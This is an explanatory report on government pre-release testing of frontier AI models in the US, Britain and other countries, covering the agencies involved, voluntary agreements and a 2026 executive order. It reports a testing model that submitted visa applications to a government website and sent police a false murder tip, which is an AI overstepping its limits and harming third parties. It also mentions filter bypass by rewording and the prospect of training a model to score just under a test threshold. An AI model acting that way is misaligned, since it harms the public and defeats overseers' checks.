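# Government review of frontier AI models before release: the United States compared with other countries

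## What government model review is and which bodies do it

In government review of frontier AI models, a state body examines a new model before its developer releases it to the public. Britain began doing this in the winter of 2023–24, and the United States followed in 2024. In both countries, a small technical team inside the government gets early access to a model from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, tries to work out what harm someone could do with it, and tells the developer what it found. They do most of this work under voluntary agreements. The European Union and China have put parts of the review process into law. Other countries have opened institutes with names similar to those of the British and American teams, but most of these institutes do rather different work. The arrangements changed several times in 2026, so which body tests which models depends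 on the date.

### A model on its way to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term has no fixed technical criteria, and a model that was at the frontier in 2024 is ordinary now.

Suppose a company finishes training such a model in March and wants to start selling it in May. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. Without safeguards, the model may well help a user who asks it to break into a hospital's network. The company therefore trains the model to refuse such requests, filters the text going in and out, and monitors for suspicious accounts.

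Pre-deployment review is the examination of an AI model by or for a government before its developer releases it. Reviewers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. One evaluation might place the model on a simulated office network and record how far into an attack it gets. Another might give testers a week to try to get past the model's filters with prompts. These tests need different versions of the model, because if the model refuses to attack the network, testers can't tell whether it could have. Developers therefore frequently provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which hosts the American testing centre.

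Suppose the team finds that the model can complete the attack, and that wording the request indirectly gets it past the filter. The company can fix the filter, delay the launch, or still release the model in May, because an evaluation only produces findings. A licensing rule would instead prohibit the company from releasing the model without a government's approval.

Testing a product before launch is different from licensing it, though the two can look alike from outside. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, compares AI models with cars. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, whereas AI companies under President Biden agreed voluntarily to share details of their models. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so cars, like AI models, don't need a licence before launch.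 But carmakers certify against binding standards, while the standards that the American AI centre helps to write are voluntary.

Government review before release is not always followed by a release. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (News Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Government testers still examined it. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, which NIST says included tests of models that were still unreleased.

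### Why governments want to look early

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre's description of its own work, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to concentrate on. In each area, the dangerous skills are also useful. A model that can find flaws in server software helps both the engineers who want to patch them and the attackers who want to break in. Both groups get the model at the same time when it launches, so testing it before release can give the engineers a head start, provided that somebody acts on what the testers find.

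Much of the science behind biological weapons is already in libraries, and a lack of practical lab skill is a good part of what has held amateurs back. The encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* quotes a December 2025 report in which Britain's institute found that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at lab work previously beyond them. This finding concerns lab work in general and does not show that anyone can now build a weapon, but a government would rather learn about such a change before a model's release than after.

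Many companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can tighten a filter or withdraw the model if they discover a problem after release. Other companies publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines and train away its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. For these open-weight models, a finding can change what the company releases only if it comes before release.

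Closed models do not stay ahead of open ones for long. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, a hacking skill that sits behind safeguards in the imaginary company's model in May would be available in an open model without those safeguards between September and December. This estimate is rough because it is based on two open models and one kind of skill.

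This is an argument against pre-deployment review as well as for it. Both of those open models come from Chinese companies. The American centre tested both, but NIST completed the GLM-5.2 assessment after the developer had put the weights online. Such a review can inform buyers and officials, but it cannot change the model. Britain's minister for AI, Narayan (2026), conceded in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the open distribution of capable models makes it impossible for any country to be "an isolated island". Early access to closed models still gives governments warning, because a government that knows what the best closed model can do in April has a fair idea of what anyone will be able to download by the end of the year.

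Companies already test their own models and publish the results in a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and risks at release. One reason for a government to repeat the work is that a company with a launch date has an interest in the results. Another is that governments know things about weapons and attacks that they will not share with a company, and the American agreements allow testing in classified environments. Narayan made a longer-term argument based on the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833, which had four inspectors for thousands of mills. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. On this view, the expertise is worth building before anyone settles what the law should be. This is a reasonable argument for having an institute, but a weaker one for leaving it without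 powers.

### How the bodies arose

The British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI models in the spring of 2023. That November, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* called it the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest, and described its task as testing new types of AI to find out what each model could do. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before deployment.

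The United States announced an AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit and placed it in NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Because NIST is a measurement agency and not a regulator, the institute could write guidance and run tests, but it had to ask companies for their models. It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to *US AI Safety Institute*, from the EA Crux Project's reference wiki. These gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes then jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first such evaluation by two governments.

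In May 2026 the American centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said that it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

Other governments followed quickly. The European Commission created its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up institutes during 2024, and in November the institutes formed an international network, which first met in San Francisco. France, India and China added their own bodies in early 2025. Australia's government announced an institute later, on 25 November 2025, and it was due to start work in early 2026 (MLex, 2025).

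In 2025 the British and American institutes and the international network all dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February, keeping the initials AISI, and said that it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not address bias or free speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Lutnick's promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", along with an assurance that the centre would keep AI systems secure. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations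 driven forward*.

The latest American change began in late September 2026, when President Trump announced a plan to rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", as IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reported. By 30 September, the new term appeared on an existing NIST topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017). By early November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In American government documents, "SI" therefore now means what "AI" meant before, and does not indicate how capable a system is. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The center's name may change again, since a June 2026 draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and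 Innovation" at NIST.

Both institutes continued to test unreleased models after they were renamed, and the American one, CAISI, signed up more companies under its new name than under its old one. But CAISI's duties now also include assessing adversaries' AI systems, looking for backdoors in them, and guarding against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This last duty requires CAISI to speak up for the industry it tests, which is a different role from the one its founders described in 2023.

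### The bodies in late 2026

The American, British, EU and Australian rows below describe the bodies as of 2026. The other rows give names and hosts as of 2025, and some details may have changed since.

| Place | Name | Founded | Parent ministry or host | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | Voluntary testing of frontier models before and after release; assessment of foreign models; voluntary standards |
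| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | 2023 | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Testing of frontier models before and after release; research on risks and safeguards |
| European Union | European AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | 2025 | No single ministry; a network of universities and research institutes | Research exchange and contact with foreign institutes |
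| Japan | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Guides to evaluation and safe use |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | Research on risks and evaluation methods |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Nanyang Technological University, with the state media and technology regulator | Research on testing, including tests across languages |
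| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Funding and conduct of safety research |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Research through a network of universities |
| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) | 2025 | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Coordination of evaluation work in existing state laboratories |
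| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Testing and monitoring; technical advice to regulators |

Canada's institute also abbreviates its name to CAISI, so in documents from 2025 and 2026 those letters can mean either of two bodies.

Only the American and British bodies have a clear record of regularly testing frontier models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute lists such testing first among its activities, and Eastern Eye names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies whose models it examines. News Times reported that the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the Mythos model for safety testing. However, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot compel a company to share anything. In September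 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access after 17 days.

The EU AI Office enforces binding rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission, and has a safety unit that works on evaluation and testing approaches, according to EUbusiness. It has legal powers but no regular role in developers' launch schedules. In China, the association in the table is the counterpart that foreign institutes meet, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, handles the security assessment and registration that chatbots need before they can open to the Chinese public, which is the closest of all these arrangements to licensing.

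Australia is harder to classify. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) reports that a minister called the country's AI Safety Institute "a national testing capability", and the institute says it has memorandums of understanding with frontier developers. But its account of its work in June 2026 described analysis, advice and joint exercises with other countries, and did not mention testing models before release. In November the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent got into a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

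The remaining institutes mostly write guidance, do research, or test models that have already been released. They do much of their joint work through the international network, whose ten members in July 2026 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (AI Security Institute, 2026). China and India are not members. The network's exercises have tested how models behave in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud. This work improves the tests themselves, and a country with no frontier developer may benefit more from better tests than from requesting early access, which a foreign company can refuse. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, opened the UK institute's expertise to other countries, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

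### The steps of a review

Wherever it happens, a review raises the same run of practical matters: authority, selection, access, testing, timing, decision and publication.

To review the model due in May, the government first needs authority from a statute, an agreement that the company signed, or an instrument such as Executive Order 14409, which singles out models with strong cyber capabilities. Someone then has to use a threshold or their own judgement to select this model rather than the company's minor update from February. Testers may get a login to the finished product, a version without safeguards, or the weights themselves, and their access limits which tests they can run. The testing has to fit into the weeks between the model's completion and its launch date, which the company would rather not move. In most countries, the company then decides what to do about the results. Finally,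 outsiders may get a full report, a paragraph in the system card, or nothing.

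## The authority behind US review

No federal statute requires a company to show the US government an AI model before releasing it. One proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluation of certain models before release, but it had not become law as of July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). American review therefore depends on two voluntary arrangements. Since August 2024, AI companies have signed agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, security agencies also review models that are unusually good at hacking. The order left the agreements in place, so the same model can fall under both.

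### Agreements with the Commerce Department

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, as the Commerce centre was then called, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They joined OpenAI and Anthropic, which had renegotiated their own agreements, bringing the number of participating companies to five. The agreements cover joint research as well as testing. NIST expects the work to lead to voluntary improvements in the companies' products, and wants it to help the government understand what AI can do and how the United States compares with its competitors.

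Evaluators from government agencies outside the Commerce Department may take part in CAISI's evaluations. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts from several agencies who regularly comment on the evaluations. A hacking specialist from an intelligence agency could therefore have helped test a model well before June 2026, but the Commerce Department would have been in charge.

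These agreements are weak because no company has to sign one. The Congressional Research Service also points out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. The May agreements covered more developers, though Meta, for one, is not among the companies NIST named.

In the same announcement, NIST described CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems. Four weeks later, the executive order put three other departments in charge of testing for the risks that most worried the White House.

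### How the executive order came about

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023. Some tasks in the new order resemble tasks in the rescinded one, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the emphasis has moved from safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

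The White House changed course in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public. Around the end of April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for a review, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to get first access to new models but not the power to block their release. Meanwhile, the White House's cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. That plan would have applied only to models used by governments.

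A draft order followed in May, but evidence about it is thin. Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by an AI model, relayed an Axios report that the draft asked companies to share models at least 90 days before public release and to give some critical infrastructure operators access too. It also described a dispute inside the administration over how to weigh deregulation against national security. Trump withdrew the draft on 21 May, according to an opinion article in American Courant, and signed the final order twelve days later.

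If the figure of 90 days is right, officials greatly shortened the government's access. They also changed the date when the access period starts, so the two versions are not directly comparable. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the result as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with its recognition that it could not ignore the security risks.

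### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is mostly about defending government networks and critical infrastructure. The review of models is in section 3, which is little more than a page long.

The order's opening lines give three departments 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of War acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's secret systems. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and businesses defend their networks. The departments must consult the White House chief of staff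 (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science and technology adviser, and the secretary of commerce (through the director of NIST). NIST is therefore only consulted, and the order does not mention CAISI.

Section 3(a) of the order requires the agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking how good models are at cyber operations, which means scoring them on a fixed set of tests so they can be compared. The agencies must then set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no number for the threshold and doesn't describe the tests. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the government decides how much a company learns about the test it has to take.

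Section 3(a) also gives the director of the NSA the power to make the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Department of War. NIST is not on this shorter list, so it helps design the process but has no guaranteed role in applying it. The wording is slightly ambiguous. "Such a determination" directly follows the instruction to set a threshold, so on a strict reading the director only chooses the threshold. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reads the clause as covering the designation of models too, and section 3 names nobody else who could designate one.

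Under 3(b), the same agencies must work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework that lets a company ask the government whether a model under development would count as covered. The company can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the company's confidential information and intellectual property and guard against leaks by insiders. It can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will receive the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

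The 30 days run backwards from the planned release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. Suppose a company plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 May and to start selling it on 15 May. The government's access would begin on 1 April at the earliest and the agencies would have until the end of the month before anyone else received the model. Thirty days is also a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. (How long reviews last in practice is a separate matter.)

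The order does not describe who qualifies as a trusted partner. Section 2 gives some idea of who should benefit, since it directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This governs how officials and courts read section 3, but it does not forbid the government to restrict a model under another law, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. Section 5 also provides that nobody gains an enforceable right from the order, so a company could not sue under 3(c) alone.

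According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the administration could not lawfully have used the order to impose licensing. It would have needed to invoke an existing statute, which the order does not do, or get a new one from Congress. Otherwise, courts would soon have blocked the licensing requirement.

That settles what the order authorises, but critics doubt that companies are free to decline review. In *What Should Be Done*, published on 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation (2026) argued that the order was really establishing an involuntary system of preapproval, and cited the government's restrictions on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI that month. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches a similar conclusion from the political left. A company that has seen the government restrict a competitor's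 model has a strong reason to volunteer, whatever section 3(c) provides. But that pressure comes from powers outside the order, which would remain if the order were withdrawn.

### How the agencies divide the work

The table gives each body's part in the review and its most closely related tasks, as of October 2026.

| Body | Designing the benchmark and framework | Designating a covered model | Related work |
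|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads jointly | No named role | Forms a clearinghouse that coordinates the discovery and repair of software flaws |
| NSA | Leads jointly, for the Department of War | Its director decides | Works with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI |
| CISA | Leads jointly, for Homeland Security | Consulted | Helps local authorities and infrastructure operators get defensive tools |
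| National Cyber Director (White House) | Consulted | Consulted | Helps to run the working group on the September 2026 accord with AI companies |
| Science and technology adviser (White House) | Consulted | Consulted | Advises on the security work with industry |
| NIST, including CAISSI | Consulted | No named role | Runs the voluntary testing agreements |

The NSA's work with industry comes from National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued on 5 June, three days after the order. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum tells the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director to help companies secure their data centres and technology, possibly through joint testing and research. It also instructs the national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to their staff and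 to ensure the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable.

So the agencies that review the models are also under orders to use them. This could make them better reviewers, because people who work with a model every day learn what it can do. It also gives them an interest in the outcome, because an agency that wants a model for its own analysts has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer, and perhaps to value the same hacking skills that would alarm a civilian tester.

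### The framework of August 2026

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the agencies had finished the framework on time but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the final version with staff from invited companies. Nolan reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. Most of what follows therefore comes from people who attended the meeting or heard about it.

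Those people told Axios that a covered frontier model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. They had seen no clear definition of "state of the art" or "national security risk". This does not quite match the order, which makes cyber capability the only criterion and does not exempt open-weight models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open models, so the exemption for open models may not last.

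More is known about how the government would protect a model. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), the framework requires a high-security environment for the model, limits on which employees can access it, and detailed access logs. Companies care about this because a copy of the weights is very valuable to a competitor or a foreign spy. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could itself attract attackers, and that participating companies might face probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

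Axios also reported that officials from various parts of the administration would share the review, with no single agency responsible for it. Under the order, the NSA director decides which models are covered, but it is much less clear who would then examine a model or tell the company about a problem. CAISI has experienced testers and would be an obvious choice, but the order does not guarantee it the work.

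Some companies that were not at the meeting may not volunteer their models because they know too little about the terms, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Developers in China have even less reason to take part. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers do not need (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

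### The Super Intelligence Force

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed on 9 September that the framework also had no procedure for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents that a model causes before its release. A model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, especially if it can browse the web and fill in forms, and a review shortly before launch comes too late to prevent that.

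On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). None of these officials comes from the Commerce Department.

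The task force was originally meant to carry out the voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in late September. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. But within a week the task force had to deal with an incident.

Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. The department had processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder. The company discovered the incidents in late September.

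The task force's leaders responded on 9 October with a statement instructing all AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and to repair any harm. They called the process "not optional" (statement printed in full in Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the statement as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

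The instruction's legal force is doubtful. The leaders cited no statute, only the government's duty to protect its systems and the memorandum of understanding it had signed with frontier developers. Curi and colleagues note that the leaders also did not explain how they would enforce the demand or what penalty a company would face if it did not respond. Just Security's objection to licensing applies here too, because an agency cannot punish anyone for disobeying unless a law authorizes it to. A company that depends on federal contracts and goodwill may comply anyway.

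The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the work is divided. Michael is building the system companies will use to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. The president's science advisers are to report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them, a much wider range of risks than the executive order covers. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

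As of mid-October 2026, Clayton was in charge of overall federal AI policy, under Trump and Wiles. The NSA director still had the power to designate a model, and the Commerce centre kept its agreements with the companies. Clayton's position brought the arrangement closer to the intelligence agencies, since the director of national intelligence oversees them, including the NSA.

### For and against putting security agencies in charge

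The argument for the NSA is that few civilians have the knowledge to judge a hacking model. If a model found a way into the software that controls a power station, for example, a tester would need to know how serious this was. That depends on whether other governments already use the same flaw, how hard it would be for a human team to find, and which American systems depend on the software. Much of this information is classified. The tests may need to be secret too, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and publishing a set of difficult attacks would help criminals. CISA's advantage is that it already works with the hospitals and utilities that would have to repair their systems before the model came out.

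These are good reasons to involve the NSA and CISA but weaker reasons to put them in charge, since the Commerce agreements already allowed classified testing and brought in experts from other agencies.

The order's scope is also narrow. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would not meet the order's criterion. CAISI does work on biological and chemical risks, but it has no equivalent power to designate a model, so the more formal of the two arrangements covers only one of the dangers the government says it worries about. The reason may be practical, since software flaws are easier to test for than biological skills and a 60-day deadline leaves little time for hard problems. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, objects to the choice of agencies, arguing in Nolan's report that oversight of AI belongs in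 a civilian agency where people can see and question it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) concentrates on the NSA director's two roles, setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. No outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, a dangerous model would go to market without this review, and if it was too sensitive, a harmless model would go through an unnecessary review.

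The Federation proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are non-profit laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. The Federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners so that a utility or software company could tell whether it qualifies.

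An extra assessor would add delay and expense, which the Federation considers manageable because the centres already have defence contracts. Those contracts also limit what the proposal can achieve. The laboratories would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they would be checking the work of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, the source of much of their income. They could probably still catch technical errors in a benchmark, but they seem less likely to tell their main customer that the threshold was in the wrong place for political reasons. The criteria for trusted partners do not have this problem, because anyone could read them. Writing them would also give NIST a task of its own under an order that otherwise only requires other departments to consult it.

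## The authority behind review in other countries

Britain and most of the smaller institutes ask developers for early access to new AI models, as the US Commerce Department does. The European Union and South Korea have passed laws that put duties on developers. China keeps a product closed to the public until the developer has filed it with a regulator. These legal differences are large, but they don't reliably indicate how much a government learns about a model before its release.

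### Britain's institute and its remit

The UK AISI is a team inside a government department, not a body set up by an Act of Parliament. It started in the science department and has been in the Cabinet Office since July 2026. It has no powers of its own, and ministers can change its remit without a vote. They did so in February 2025, when they gave the institute its present name. In a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, they also gave it new partners, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office.

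The UK body's remit has always been research. In its founding document, the government argued that companies' own safety work followed no common standard and that officials needed to understand the technology before regulating it. The body could do this research without the power to compel companies, as long as they kept agreeing to cooperate.

Developers accepted testing before release at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, but by the following spring a committee of MPs was worried by reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not get some of the models, according to Computer Weekly. The government has since signed memoranda of understanding with several developers, and the institute has added one on research with Google DeepMind. Such memoranda record what both sides intend to do. The government's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI describes itself as voluntary and not legally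 binding, so neither side could take the other to court if a model was not provided.

The interruption of September 2026 showed how little the institute could do when a third party objected. The request to hold models back came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, Britain had for some time been getting access to new models only after the United States. Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model to a set of American organisations and did not give it to the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted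 a model.

The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, counted from the first press report on 24 September to the report on 11 October that the US government had reversed its position. Anthropic had already held models back by 24 September, so the institute probably went without some of them for longer. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that developers were free to share models with Britain without running afoul of the Trump administration. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

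### Whether Britain will legislate

The British government once planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. It made this promise in its reply to the same committee of MPs, where it also agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The plan for the institute was modest, because its stated aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, and an Act can give a body a permanent existence and a budget without giving it the right to demand anything.

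The government then moved away from the plan. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. In a written answer headed *AI Security Institute*, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* noted that the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which lists the laws the government intends to pass, announced 37 bills but no further regulation of AI.

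Pressure for a law returned in the autumn. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The missing elements include a statutory power to get access to models, safety evidence before release, and a power to stop a deployment. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access nor "action when public and company safety assessments differ". On 5 December the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, Blaise Metreweli, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

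The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law the next day. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports the argument that a British law would do little to restrain the American and Chinese companies that build the frontier models, and that it might leave Britain without the technology it needs to defend itself. The government prefers an international agreement, which it hopes to reach while it chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office wants the agreement to let independent experts check how developers manage risks.

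Reynolds's argument is stronger against a power to block models than against a power to see them. A company might well skip a mid-sized market to avoid months of delay, but it seems less likely to skip one to avoid a test it already takes voluntarily. Avoiding legislation also did not protect Britain's access in September.

A law might not have protected this early access, though. Parliament can't order a company in San Francisco to send its unreleased model to London. It can only make testing a condition of selling the model in Britain. A company could then launch in the United States first and submit the model to the institute when it was ready to sell in Britain. Britain would be sure of seeing the model before it went on sale there, but that would be too late for an open-weight model, which anyone could download after the American launch. For open-weight models, the early access that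 companies now grant voluntarily is more useful than anything Parliament could require on its own.

The Cabinet Office has left open the possibility of legislation. The AI minister promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government is considering whether to add AI risks to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The government's ideas so far concern the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and would not give the institute access to models before release.

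### The smaller institutes

The AI institutes in Japan, Singapore, Canada, India, France and Australia have no legal power to demand a frontier model, and in most of these countries no general AI law backs them.

Japan has a law, the AI Promotion Act of May 2025. It asks businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful uses and give advice, but it contains no penalties and doesn't require review before release. The Japanese institute's guides to evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) are also only advice. Singapore relies on detailed but voluntary model governance frameworks and on shared testing tools. Both countries mainly influence how companies test their models, and leave the testing to the companies.

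Canada came closer to binding rules with its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have put duties on the makers of high-impact systems. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament, two months after the Canadian institute opened.

India briefly took a much stricter approach. On 1 March 2024, its technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Startups and investors protested, lawyers asked which statute authorized this, and within two weeks the ministry replaced the demand with a request that platforms label such models. The institute that India announced in January 2025 has no role in granting permission.

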